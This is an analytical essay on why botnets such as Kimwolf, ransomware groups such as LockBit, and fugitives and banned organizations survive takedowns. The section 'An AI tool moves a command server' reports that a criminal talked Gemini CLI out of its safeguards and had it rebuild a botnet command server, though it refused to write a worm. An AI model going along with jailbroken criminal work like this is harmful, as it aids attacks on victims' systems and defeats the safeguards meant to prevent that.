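BADBOX 2.0 is a botnet of cheap Android television boxes, tablets and projectors. Many have the malicious program installed before anyone buys them, so the operators don't have to break into them, while others pick it up from unofficial app stores. Google and several security companies partly disrupted the botnet in March 2025, when they knew of more than a million infected devices. When Google sued the unnamed operators that July, it put the number at more than ten million, though some of the increase may reflect better counting. A factory reset doesn't remove the program if it was installed at the factory. Often the practical solution is to throw the device away, which few owners will do while it still works.

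Aisuru and Kimwolf grew very fast by more conventional means. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* put Aisuru at about 500,000 devices in the autumn of 2025, after it had doubled in four weeks. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated 1 to 4 million devices. The gap between Cloudflare's two figures gives an idea of how uncertain such counts are. Kimwolf, which the same operators built from Aisuru, had more than 2 million Android television boxes by mid-January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). Much of its growth came from reaching devices on home networks that are normally shielded from the internet.

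In December 2025 defenders twice took down the domains through which Kimwolf's devices received orders. *Kimwolf v7*, by the security team Unit 42, describes a version found soon afterwards that was built to survive a third attempt. It looked up its servers' addresses in records on a public blockchain, which no domain company can delete, and if that failed it connected to a hidden server on the anonymity network Tor. Between 18 December and the end of January, 22 servers carrying the same digital key appeared in one range of addresses, so a human team needed roughly six weeks to rebuild and harden its command channel. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes another botnet with four separate channels, one of which also used a blockchain.

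The seizures of March 2026 followed, and in May Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, reported. Cloudflare reported about 130 floods above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The number therefore rose sixfold just after the seizures and fell later. In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) called the fall "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets. The May arrest fits the timing of the fall at least as well, and botnets don't cause every large flood. Even after the fall, there were nearly twice as many of these floods as in the first quarter.

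A takedown may also help the botnet's rivals. After a security company disclosed in January how Kimwolf was spreading, several other botnets copied the method and competed for the same vulnerable devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). If the authorities disable one of them but nobody fixes the devices, the others have less competition. Cloudflare reported that new variants kept appearing through the summer, and that there were about three times as many attacks of all sizes as a year earlier. Defenders may have suppressed the largest attacks, but they have not eliminated the family of botnets behind them.

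### An AI tool moves a command server

Kimwolf's operators spent weeks of skilled work on their command channel. A much smaller case from the same spring suggests that some of this work is getting easier. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, is based on 200 session logs of a Russian-speaking criminal using Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers. The criminal controlled eight computers in a dental clinic.

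On 23 March 2026, after security software had begun blocking connections to the old command server, the criminal told the AI to study a guide to moving the server. Six minutes later, the AI had a new one running. It had written the code, installed it and fixed two errors without help.

But none of the eight computers had connected to the new server. The criminal learned this after returning from a break an hour and a half later. The AI eventually worked out that the computers' traffic was being split between the old server and the new one. It asked the criminal to switch off the old one, and ten minutes later all eight were back. The whole move took two hours and forty minutes. Building the server took six minutes, but regaining control of the botnet took much longer, partly because the criminal was away.

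This case is also easier than recovering from a takedown. The criminal chose to move and still had the old server, and the split traffic suggests that both servers were behind an address the infected computers already knew. If police seize that address, the infected computers can't find the new server. The operator must have set up another way to reach the devices beforehand, as Kimwolf's operators did, because an AI agent can't restore contact afterwards by working faster.

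Attackers now need less expertise. In the month of logs, the criminal wrote 11% of the text and the AI wrote the rest. The instructions for the whole command operation fit into three text files totaling four printed pages, and anyone who obtains them can give them to another AI agent. Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but matter less when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. The files could help a botnet lineage survive, as Mirai's published code did, but their next user would hardly need to know how to program.

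The AI refused to write a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, even though the criminal had talked it out of its safeguards for much of the other work. According to the logs, the criminal gave up and turned to something else when they could not get around such a refusal. The botnet therefore stayed the size of one dental clinic, though a criminal using a model without such safeguards might not have met the same obstacle.

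### What the surviving botnets could still do

An infected computer without an operator, like most of those in Conficker after 2009, receives no new orders, but it still shows other criminals where to find neglected machines. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses in the Gameover Zeus botnet also appeared among Conficker's, far more than chance would produce, since each had infected only a small share of all computers. The overlap was still 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which is less prone to counting errors. A new botnet can therefore use neglected machines that an older one infected.

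Botnets of cameras and television boxes are good at flooding targets with traffic. The largest attacks by the four botnets of March 2026 reached about 30 terabits per second. Cloudflare says that about 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centers offline, so the operators could disable almost any single target that had not paid for protection. They could not disable the whole internet, because Cloudflare's network can absorb 500 terabits per second and most attacks end within ten minutes.

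A botnet of ordinary computers is more versatile, because its operator can install any program on them. For eight years Sality's operator used them mainly to redirect cryptocurrency payments, which brought in at least $150,000. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operator used the same computers to flood a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv. The operator could just as easily have used the same channel to send a program that erased every disk on the network. Nothing in the botnet's design prevented this, so it would have taken only a change in the operator's aims.

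## How ransomware groups survive police action

The most valuable parts of a ransomware group are its people. Unlike the hijacked cameras in a botnet, they can join a competitor after a takedown, where they sometimes continue a crime they had already started. Police have therefore broken up several large groups without doing much to reduce the number of attacks.

### How the business works

The core developers write the program that encrypts victims' files. They also run a leak site, where they publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay, and a private panel on which affiliates prepare attacks. An affiliate often buys access to a company's network from a hacker who breaks in and sells the access. The affiliate then copies sensitive files, encrypts the originals and demands money for the decryption key and for keeping the stolen files private. A negotiator, who may be the affiliate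 or someone hired, bargains with the victim, and launderers turn the cryptocurrency into money the criminals can spend.

LockBit's records, which an unknown hacker stole and published in May 2025, show how the group split the proceeds. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) traced 19 addresses that had received ransoms. In 16 cases, 19% to 20% of the money went to an address the group kept, and the rest moved on, presumably to the affiliate.

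Access costs little compared with what ransoms bring in. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found about $14 million in payments to sellers of access in 2025 and about $820 million in ransoms, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The average price of access to a company fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The median ransom was nearly $60,000, enough to buy access more than 130 times, so police would have to raise the price enormously before it made much difference to an affiliate.

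| Role | What police usually reach | What can move to another group |
|---|---|---|
| Core developers | Servers, source code and often names, but rarely the people | Skills and code, but not the brand's reputation |
| Affiliates | Those who live in or visit countries that extradite | Skills, contacts and sometimes stolen data |
| Sellers of access | Servers and accounts, and some of the people | Their entire stock, since they sell to anyone |
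| Negotiators | Records of their chats | Almost everything |
| Launderers | Accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges | Their services, which many groups share |

TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, argues in *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* that police should concentrate on the suppliers, whose security is weaker than the ransomware groups'. It also found affiliates in countries that cooperate with foreign police.

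The leaked LockBit chats include an example of how affiliates move between groups. One victim could not understand why it was negotiating with LockBit when a group called RansomHub had attacked it. The affiliate explained that they had changed groups and brought the victim's data with them.

### LockBit before Operation Cronos

LockBit appeared in 2019 and became the largest business of this kind. *Operation Cronos*, by Britain's National Crime Agency, attributes 25% of ransomware attacks in the year before the takedown to LockBit. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports more than 2,500 victims and $500 million in ransoms in total.

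The police operation became public on 19 and 20 February 2024. Investigators from the agency, the FBI and their partners had already been inside LockBit's systems and had copied the source code and a list of 194 affiliates. They now seized the leak site and the panel. They also shut down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and took over the servers of a tool that affiliates used to steal data, as Police Professional reported in *NCA leads global operation to disrupt ‘world’s most harmful cybercrime group’*. Two suspects were in custody, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. The agency had about 1,000 keys that victims could use to recover their files.

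Until then most takedowns had ended with a police notice on an empty website. This time the police kept LockBit's site running, with the same design and the countdown timers once used to threaten victims, and published details about the group there day after day. Affiliates who logged in to the panel found a message addressed to them by name. The police also revealed that LockBit had kept stolen data after victims had paid for its deletion. They wanted to undermine the trust LockBit relied on, since affiliates have to believe that the developers will protect their identities and pass on their share, and victims who pay have to believe that the group will keep its word.

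### What came back

LockBit had a new leak site within five days of the police action. Its administrator, who used the name LockBitSupp, admitted neglecting a software update. The new site listed many old victims, though, so the quick return made the group's recovery look greater than it was.

In May 2024 American, British and Australian authorities identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, and imposed sanctions on him. The National Crime Agency reported at the time that only 69 affiliates remained active and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. Castaño and colleagues, citing Chainalysis, report that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

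The database stolen a year later shows how far the group had declined. It covers December 2024 to April 2025 and lists 75 accounts, 62 of them labeled "newbie". LockBit had once been able to choose among experienced criminals, but now it was selling entry to a junior program for $777. Judging by their usernames, at least seven people had stayed on from before the takedown. The Bitcoin addresses in the chats received about 6.8 bitcoins, worth between $500,000 and $750,000 at the time. That is less than $200,000 a month, compared with an average of about $10 million a month in the group's first four years. The true figure may be higher, because some affiliates offered a discount for paying in Monero, a harder-to-trace cryptocurrency.

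LockBit then stopped naming new victims in the second quarter of 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025), a quarterly survey by a security company. In September it released LockBit 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. It claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest group in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Its share of all claims was still under 8%, compared with 20% to 30% in the past. Anyone who assessed Operation Cronos in the summer of 2025 could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the group was finished.

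The comeback faded within months. LockBit claimed fewer victims each quarter and dropped out of the ten largest groups in the third, according to Davison (2026) in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*. The tracking site RansomLook, on its page *Lockbit5*, counted 18 new LockBit claims in the 30 days to 22 August, when all groups together were making about a thousand a month.

LockBit is also attacking in different places. More than half of its victims used to be American, but in early 2026 only about a fifth were, while the group accounted for 37% of the claimed ransomware victims in Mexico and 31% in Brazil. Check Point suspected that LockBit was avoiding countries with aggressive police, but could not rule out that it had recruited affiliates from other parts of the world. The group still claims some American targets. Three weeks after describing LockBit as dismantled, SC Media reported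 in *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026) that the group had claimed in August to have stolen data from US Bank. The bank said it had found no sign of a break-in.

LockBit is best described as a suppressed organization. It kept its name and apparently its administrator, but lost most of its market and nearly all of its standing.

### Three groups that ended

Conti, once as dominant as LockBit later became, ended because of a political statement. In February 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, it announced its full support for the Russian government. Within days somebody with access to its systems, reportedly a Ukrainian, published tens of thousands of its internal messages. They showed that Conti was run like a company, with salaried programmers, managers and a recruitment department. Paying Conti now looked like paying an ally of a government under sanctions,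 and victims' lawyers advised against it. The leaders shut the brand down that May.

Conti operated for about two years before its members dispersed into smaller groups, including Black Basta and Royal. Four years later, Check Point identified the operator of a group called Devman as a former affiliate of Conti and Black Basta. The operator's name appeared on Interpol's wanted list in January 2026, and all three of Devman's websites were offline by early February. Conti and its successors have been active for six years in total.

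The FBI shut down Hive, a ransomware group with more than 1,500 victims, after seven months inside its network. From July 2022, agents secretly copied the decryption keys for victims' files and gave them to more than 300 organizations under attack, which saved an estimated $130 million in ransoms. The FBI and its German and Dutch partners seized Hive's servers in January 2023. The covert phase probably did more good than the seizure, because Hive's affiliates spent those months on attacks that earned them nothing. Hive never returned under that name. A new group, Hunters International, appeared that October with much of Hive's code, which it said it had bought, and was gone by mid-2025.

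In December 2023 the FBI seized the website of ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, and offered decryption keys to more than 500 victims. ALPHV's developers still had a copy of the site's cryptographic key, so they and the FBI repeatedly seized the site from each other. ALPHV then dropped its rule against attacking hospitals and promised affiliates 90% of each ransom.

Two months later an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. The attack cost the company's owner billions of dollars, and the owner paid a $22 million ransom. ALPHV's developers kept all of the ransom, put a fake police notice on their own website and disappeared. The affiliate still had the stolen data and took it to RansomHub, which briefly became the largest ransomware group before it too went silent in 2025.

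The police disruption left ALPHV operating but more reckless, and its own developers shut it down ten weeks later. They may have calculated that a damaged brand was worth less than one large theft. If so, the FBI helped end the group, though not in a way it would have wanted.

### Safe haven, replaceable staff and steady income

The usual explanation for these groups' survival is that Russia shelters them. Its constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and its authorities have mostly left ransomware groups alone as long as they attack foreigners. The groups behave as if their protection depends on this condition. The leaked database includes a Russian organization and another Russian-speaking victim. Both times, the affiliate told LockBit's administrator, who offered a free program to unlock the files and blamed an infiltrator for the attack.

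Russia can also withdraw the protection. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of the REvil group at the request of the United States. Cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, and several of those convicted were released in 2025 because they had spent long enough in detention. People who leave Russia lose the protection. Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, who is accused of writing software for LockBit, in 2024 and later extradited him to the United States.

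A safe haven explains why Khoroshev is free but not why LockBit survived, since the leaders of Conti, Hive and ALPHV were mostly out of reach as well and their organizations still ended. A safe haven isn't always necessary for survival, either. In June 2025, French police arrested several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals data for ransom. More than a year later, the name accounted for 4% of the cases in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), a quarterly report from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks.

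Replaceable staff explain much more about how the crime as a whole survives. Rivals are ready to hire whoever loses a job. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) notes that dominant groups tend to collapse eventually, through policing or infighting, and that several competitors are now large enough to absorb the affiliates of any group that disappeared. A dissatisfied affiliate can also start a new group. The Gentlemen, one of the two largest groups of 2026, began when an affiliate left a group called Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The founder had worked with LockBit and two other groups before Qilin, and brought access to about 14,700 devices that had already been hacked.

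The affiliates a ransomware group recruits after police action are not always as good as those it lost. LockBit recruited many beginners and earned very little. The groups that gained from its decline were those that attracted experienced affiliates, who need a developer they can trust. Reputation is probably the hardest thing for a ransomware group to replace, and police have learned to attack it.

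AI is making skilled criminals easier to replace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone criminals who sustained attacks on many victims at once, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Arresting most of a group disrupts it less if one remaining member can use AI to do the others' work.

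Income gives all these people a reason to continue, although each group described here lost most of its revenue at some point. Total income across the groups has stayed fairly steady, and it is high enough, and costs low enough, that newcomers keep arriving. Replaceable staff and steady total income together explain the lineage, while the safe haven mainly explains why a few experienced leaders remain free to start again after every failure.

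### Evil Corp and the effect of sanctions

Governments have been unable to arrest the members of Evil Corp, a Moscow group that stole more than $100 million from bank accounts before it turned to ransomware. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, married the daughter of a former officer of the Russian security service. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, his father-in-law used his influence to protect the group.

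In December 2019 the United States charged Yakubets and put Evil Corp under sanctions, which made it illegal for Americans to pay the group. The charges and sanctions did not make the members easier to arrest, but companies that negotiate ransoms refused to deal with them, and insurers would not cover the payments. As a result, Evil Corp could no longer collect ransoms from most of its richest victims.

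The group responded by hiding its identity. It released one program after another under new names, including WastedLocker, Hades and Macaw, but researchers kept recognizing its code. By 2022 some of its members were using LockBit's program. So many criminals used that program that a victim could not tell who was behind an attack. The National Crime Agency described Aleksandr Ryzhenkov as Yakubets's right-hand man, and in October 2024 it identified him as a LockBit affiliate who had demanded at least $100 million from victims.

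The sanctions reduced an independent organization to a customer of another one, which took a fifth of its proceeds, but its members kept working. The sanctions work only while victims know whom they are paying, so every disguise the group adopts weakens them until somebody exposes it.

The 2024 sanctions against Khoroshev made it legally risky to pay any LockBit affiliate. They also make the effect of Operation Cronos harder to assess, because the seizure, the public humiliation and the sanctions all came within three months. LockBit's revenue fell afterward, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

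### What the totals show

If police action had reduced ransomware crime overall, the reduction should appear in the totals. Chainalysis publishes the best-known estimates of ransoms paid, and Check Point counts the victims named on leak sites.

| Year | Ransoms traced | Share of victims who paid | Victims named on leak sites | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1.25 billion | 72% | – | – |
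| 2024 | $892 million | 64% | 977 in the first quarter | 51 in the first quarter |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28% or 29% | about 1,600 in the third quarter | 85 in the third quarter |
| 2026 | – | – | 2,830 in the third quarter | 117 in the third quarter |

Payments have fallen by more than a quarter since 2023, while the number of victims named has grown rapidly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis as calling the trend "a major win against the ransomware ecosystem", but the decline may not last. Payments also fell by more than a third in 2022, then set a record in 2023. Recent totals may also be too low, because Chainalysis keeps finding older payments. It first put the total for 2024 at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, as Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* explains. If the total for 2025 passes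 $900 million, as Chainalysis expects it might, the fall reported for that year will become a rise of about 1%.

The timing also makes it hard to credit police alone for the drop in ransom payments. Police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024 and ALPHV disappeared in March, but Chainalysis found that payments slowed only in the second half of the year. Experienced affiliates may have taken some months to finish work they had already begun. Alternatively, something else may have caused the slowdown. Chainalysis lists better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators alongside police action.

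The fall in the share of victims who pay is harder to dismiss, but the sources disagree about its size. For 2024, Coveware put the share at between a quarter and a little over a third, while Chainalysis put it at 64%, so they cannot be measuring the same population. Their estimates are closer now, with Coveware reporting that nearly 80% of cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. It is therefore fairly certain that most victims now refuse to pay, but much less clear whether most used to pay.

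Payment rates also affect the victim counts, because leak sites mostly name victims who have not paid. If Chainalysis's rates are right, about 36 of every 100 victims refused to pay in 2024 and about 71 in 2025. The lists could therefore have almost doubled without any more attacks, but they grew by only half. If Coveware's steadier rates are right, most of that growth would have to reflect a real increase in attacks. The increase in 2026 is easier to interpret because payment rates have stayed near their low. The number of victims named in the third quarter was about three-quarters higher than a year before, so either there were many more attacks or the criminals made many more false claims.

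Companies' victim counts also differ. For the third quarter of 2026, Check Point counted 2,830 victims and the consumer website Comparitech counted 2,627, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives almost 3,000. These differences are small compared with the growth since 2024. But all three figures depend on what criminals choose to publish, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

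Official statistics are not much help because many victims don't report attacks. The FBI received 2,825 complaints about ransomware in 2023 and 3,156 in 2024, while reported losses fell from about $60 million to $12 million, a small fraction of the ransoms that Chainalysis traced. Agents inside Hive's network found that only about a fifth of its victims had gone to the police. Estimates of ransom payments may also be too low. *Money Over Morals* (2022) used Conti's leaked chats to trace more than $80 million to Conti and its predecessor, over five times as much as earlier public data had shown.

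Nearly every source agrees that the ransomware market has fragmented, as Europol observed in 2024. The ten largest groups accounted for 71% of victims named in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third. Coveware finds even less concentration than Check Point. No group exceeds 6% of Coveware's cases, while Check Point puts Qilin at 13% and The Gentlemen at 12%. But the trend can change quickly. In May 2026 Check Point announced that the market was consolidating again, and two quarters later it reported record fragmentation.

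### Suppression of groups, displacement of attacks

Displacement means that a crime moves to another offender or place when police act against it, rather than becoming rarer. There is evidence of both displacement and suppression, depending on whether one looks at a group, the number of attacks or the money.

Police have done well against individual groups. LockBit has remained far below its former size for more than two and a half years, and Hive is gone. If containment means holding one named organization at a low level, these groups were containable, even though almost none of their leaders went to prison.

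Police takedowns seem to have shifted attacks to other groups. After LockBit, ALPHV, Black Basta and RansomHub had vanished or shrunk, Qilin and Akira took their place, and 2025 set a record for victims named on leak sites, as Google Cloud reported. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the takedowns, so they may have prevented some, but they didn't prevent enough to reverse the trend.

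Displacement can also make matters worse for victims. A large group has a reason to restore the files of victims who pay, because future victims will hear whether it did, but a small group that expects to change its name in three months has no such reason. Check Point cites a small group called Obscura, whose faulty program permanently destroys any file larger than a gigabyte, whether or not the victim pays.

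Ransomware as a whole may be suppressed, but only as measured by total payments. These are still below their peak, even though far more groups now share them. Police deserve only part of the credit, because the immediate cause is that victims refuse to pay. Payments will stay down only if victims keep refusing, and refusal would be useless against an opponent that did not want money.

Takedowns alone achieve so little because ransomware groups turn over quickly. Of the 91 groups that named victims in the second quarter of 2026, 25 named none in the third. Another 51 groups that had named none in the second quarter did so in the third, bringing the total to 117. Police caused few of the disappearances. Groups were already disappearing faster than any police force could shut them down, and twice as many arrived to replace them.

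## How wanted people and banned organizations stay at large

Most leaders of ransomware groups don't need to hide, because the authorities where they live leave them alone. Other wanted people have stayed free for a decade or more while armies or national police forces searched for them. They usually did so by giving up much of what had made them dangerous. Most organizations that kept their strength operated in places where they didn't need to hide.

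### Three men in hiding

Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda, evaded the United States for almost ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He escaped from the mountains of Tora Bora in Afghanistan that December. By 2006 he was living in a large walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, about half a mile from the country's main military academy. Two brothers and their families hid him there. The house had no telephone or internet connection, and the household burned its rubbish so that nobody could search it.

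The Americans found the house by tracking one of the brothers, who was also bin Laden's courier and whom al-Qaeda members called Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Prisoners gave interrogators the courier's nickname, but the Americans took years to connect it to a real person. In 2010 American intelligence traced his phone calls and followed him home. On 2 May 2011 a team of Navy SEALs killed bin Laden and both brothers. President Obama said afterwards that there must have been some support network in Pakistan, but that the United States did not know who belonged to it. No public evidence has shown that Pakistan's leaders knew where bin Laden was. Bin Laden had kept writing to his deputies until his death, though he could not supervise an attack.

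Radovan Karadžić, the wartime president of the Bosnian Serbs, stayed free for thirteen years after a United Nations tribunal charged him in July 1995. At first he barely hid, staying in office until July 1996 and keeping much of his influence for a while afterward. NATO had tens of thousands of troops in Bosnia, but governments feared casualties and a return to war, so the troops had orders to arrest suspects only if they happened to come across them. Karadžić then disappeared with help from bodyguards, sympathizers and probably members of the Serbian security services. There was no sign that he still directed anyone by the time he was living in Belgrade as Dragan Dabić, a bearded practitioner of alternative medicine who gave public lectures and wrote for a health magazine.

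A political change in Serbia led to his arrest. The European Union had made closer ties with Serbia conditional on cooperation with the tribunal, and a government that wanted those ties took office on 7 July 2008. It replaced the head of the security service, and Serbia announced the arrest two weeks after the government took office. The timing suggests that somebody in the service could have found him sooner.

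Matteo Messina Denaro, a Sicilian Mafia boss, was in hiding from 1993 to 2023. He spent the last years in Campobello di Mazara, a few kilometers from the town where he was born. Relatives and associates looked after him, and a local man, Andrea Bonafede, let him use his identity. The police found notes about his cancer in his sister's home and searched health records for a patient who matched. They arrested him at a clinic in Palermo, where he had come for treatment as Bonafede.

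Messina Denaro kept more power than the other two. He ran the Mafia in his province through handwritten notes that relatives and shepherds carried, and front men invested for him in supermarkets and wind farms. But he never controlled the Sicilian Mafia as a whole. In 2013 prison microphones recorded Salvatore Riina, its former head, complaining that Messina Denaro cared more about wind turbines than about the organization.

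All three men lived in towns or cities, and none relied on sophisticated technology. A few loyal people and a false name, or a house that nobody visited, were enough. A fugitive who attempts little else can apparently stay at large by ordinary means.

### Four organizations that lasted

Staying at large is harder for an organization than for a person, because an organization has to pay its members and replace those it loses. The four below did this in different ways.

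| Organization | What mainly sustained it | Its worst losses | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda | Affiliates with their own territory and income; shelter in Afghanistan and Iran | Its Afghan base in 2001; its leaders in 2011 and 2022 | Weak leadership, strong affiliates in Africa |
| FARC | Countryside the state did not control; cocaine money | Three top commanders from 2008 to 2011; most members in the 2016 peace | No longer exists as one organization, but has several successors |
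| ELN | Shelter in Venezuela; extortion, cocaine and gold | Much of its membership in 1973 | Thousands of members, under attack on both sides of the border |
| 'Ndrangheta | Kinship; cocaine and extortion | Hundreds of members in mass trials | Active in southern Italy and abroad |

Al-Qaeda's central leadership has survived, but with little power. The United States drove it from its Afghan camps in 2001, and in 2022 an American drone strike killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul. The UN Monitoring Team (2025), a group of experts that reports to the Security Council, found the leadership weak and its guidance to affiliates "mostly ineffectual". Its *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) noted "lingering questions" about whether Sayf al-Adl, the presumed leader, was in charge.

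Al-Qaeda's affiliates are doing much better. The UN team found that JNIM in West Africa and al-Shabab in East Africa were still gaining territory, according to The New Arab's *UN experts warn of IS, al-Qaeda threats in Africa*. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, which summarizes the team's findings for the first half of 2026, lists a major JNIM offensive in Mali. *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, says the same UN report traced a $50 million ransom from JNIM to al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Al-Qaeda is now something between an organization and a lineage, because money still reaches its leaders but their orders have little effect.

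The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) was a Marxist guerrilla army that fought the state for half a century. It grew in jungle and mountain regions where the government had few police or roads, and it taxed the coca trade there. Around 2002 it had close to 20,000 fighters. It ended through a peace accord signed in November 2016 rather than through defeat, and thousands of its fighters handed in their weapons the following year.

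Some commanders rejected the accord or later abandoned it. The Star's *Colombia's illegal armed groups grew in 2023* (2024) describes a Colombian security report that put the larger dissident network, the EMC, at 3,859 members and a rival, the Segunda Marquetalia, at 1,751. About 3,600 of these members were armed combatants, roughly half the number of fighters who had disarmed, though many were new recruits. The EMC had split in two by the end of 2024, according to *ELN, FARC-EMC*, a page of the Uppsala conflict database (UCDP).

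The peace accord removed one organization but left in place the conditions that had sustained it. Colombia's armed bands have since diversified, Pellet Lastra wrote on the accord's tenth anniversary (*Una efímera ilusión*, 2026). The Ideas for Peace Foundation estimated that the country's illegal armed groups had a combined 27,000 members in January, 23.4% more than two years earlier (Colombia One). The foundation counted at least 13 regions with active fighting between groups, more than at any time since 2016 (Colombia Reports, *Colombia's illegal armed groups have 27,000 members*).

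The ELN, or National Liberation Army, Colombia's other old guerrilla group, came much closer to destruction. *National Liberation Army (ELN)* (2026), a profile by InSight Crime, which investigates crime in Latin America, describes an army offensive in 1973 that wiped out much of the group. The survivors retreated toward the Venezuelan border and rebuilt. From the late 1990s, Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, favored the group. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the ELN worked with Venezuelan security forces and helped the government control border areas. When the FARC disarmed, the ELN moved into some of its territory.

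Estimates of how much of the ELN is in Venezuela vary widely. InSight Crime estimates that the group has about 6,300 members, with about 20% of them, or 1,260, in Venezuela. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, cites another report of 2,500 combatants there and says most commanders and fighters are believed to shelter in the country. Fighters cross back and forth, so any count may soon be out of date. EUAA also cites 2021 figures according to which three-quarters of the 8,600 cattle ranchers in the Venezuelan state of Apure were each paying the ELN $200 to $400 a month. If they all paid throughout the year, the ELN would collect between $15 million and $31 million from them.

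The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, is made up of families linked by marriage. It has no foreign protector and does not hold territory with an army, but a member who testifies usually has to accuse relatives, so the police have always found fewer informers in it than in the Sicilian Mafia. Family ties also make succession simple. After rivals murdered Paolo De Stefano in 1985, his son Giuseppe eventually became one of the organization's most senior figures. Giuseppe spent five years on the run before the police caught him in 2008 in an apartment in his home city with his wife and children.

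Italy has convicted many 'Ndrangheta members, with more than 200 convictions in one trial that ended in November 2023. The clans have remained among Europe's main cocaine importers, and police in Italy and Germany arrested dozens of suspected members in April 2025. A capable state can evidently imprison a large part of a family-based organization without ending it, because the families keep supplying new members and the cocaine trade keeps paying them.

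### Secrecy and effectiveness

In *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro asked how underground groups control their members and whether those controls make the groups easier to catch. Like employers, the leaders of these groups rely on people who rarely want exactly what they want. Some members take money for themselves, while others choose targets that turn supporters against the cause. Leaders can limit this by demanding reports, checking accounts and punishing offenders. But police can seize the reports and ledgers as evidence, and they can watch any meetings.

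In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro argues that leaders trade security against efficiency when managing money and against control when managing violence. A leader who keeps no accounts will lose funds to theft and waste. Most leaders accept some security risk. Boing Boing (2013) summarizes an article in which Shapiro argues that successful groups keep detailed records, even though a captured leader's files can unravel the organization, because unsupervised members tend to carry out chaotic and self-defeating attacks.

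To stay hidden for years, a fugitive leader has to communicate rarely or find an exceptionally safe way of doing it, because the risk from each message adds up. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of revealing the hiding place. A leader who sends one a month has about a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years (0.99^120). With one message a week, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The 1% is invented, and the real risk varies with the messenger, but any constant risk per message accumulates in the same way.

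Working in small units also limits what a group can do. If the members of a four-person cell know only one another, a captured member can betray at most three people. But four people cannot seize a town, and forty such cells could do it only by sharing a plan and a schedule, which requires the messages and contacts that the small cells were supposed to avoid.

Bin Laden's letters fit this account. In 1999, when al-Qaeda had its Afghan base, Zawahiri could write to a member in Yemen to complain about a vague expense report and ask what had happened to two old fax machines. Ten years later, a courier carried bin Laden's letters out of Abbottabad on flash drives, and a reply could take weeks or months. Bin Laden urged affiliates to stop killing Muslim civilians, with little effect. He also asked for plans to attack aircraft carrying President Obama and General David Petraeus, but neither attack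 took place.

Bin Laden kept some authority while in hiding. In 2010 he turned down al-Shabab's request for a public merger, and al-Qaeda announced the merger only after his death. Refusing a request took only one letter, which may be why he kept this power longer than his ability to organize attacks.

Secrecy explains only part of al-Qaeda's decline. While bin Laden was in hiding, his subordinates in Pakistan's tribal areas helped prepare the London bombings of July 2005. They could train recruits in person because the Pakistani state had little control there. Al-Qaeda later lost its ability to organize attacks abroad, partly because bin Laden was hard to reach and partly because American drones killed many of these subordinates.

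The FARC is a better test because it changed from an open army into a more hidden one. In the late 1990s it had camps, roads and a command that could assemble large forces. In November 1998 well over a thousand of its fighters captured Mitú, a provincial capital, and held it for three days. Shortly afterwards the government withdrew its troops from an area the size of Switzerland for peace talks, and the FARC ran that area for more than three years. The army knew roughly where the FARC was but lacked the means to drive it out, so the FARC needed little secrecy.

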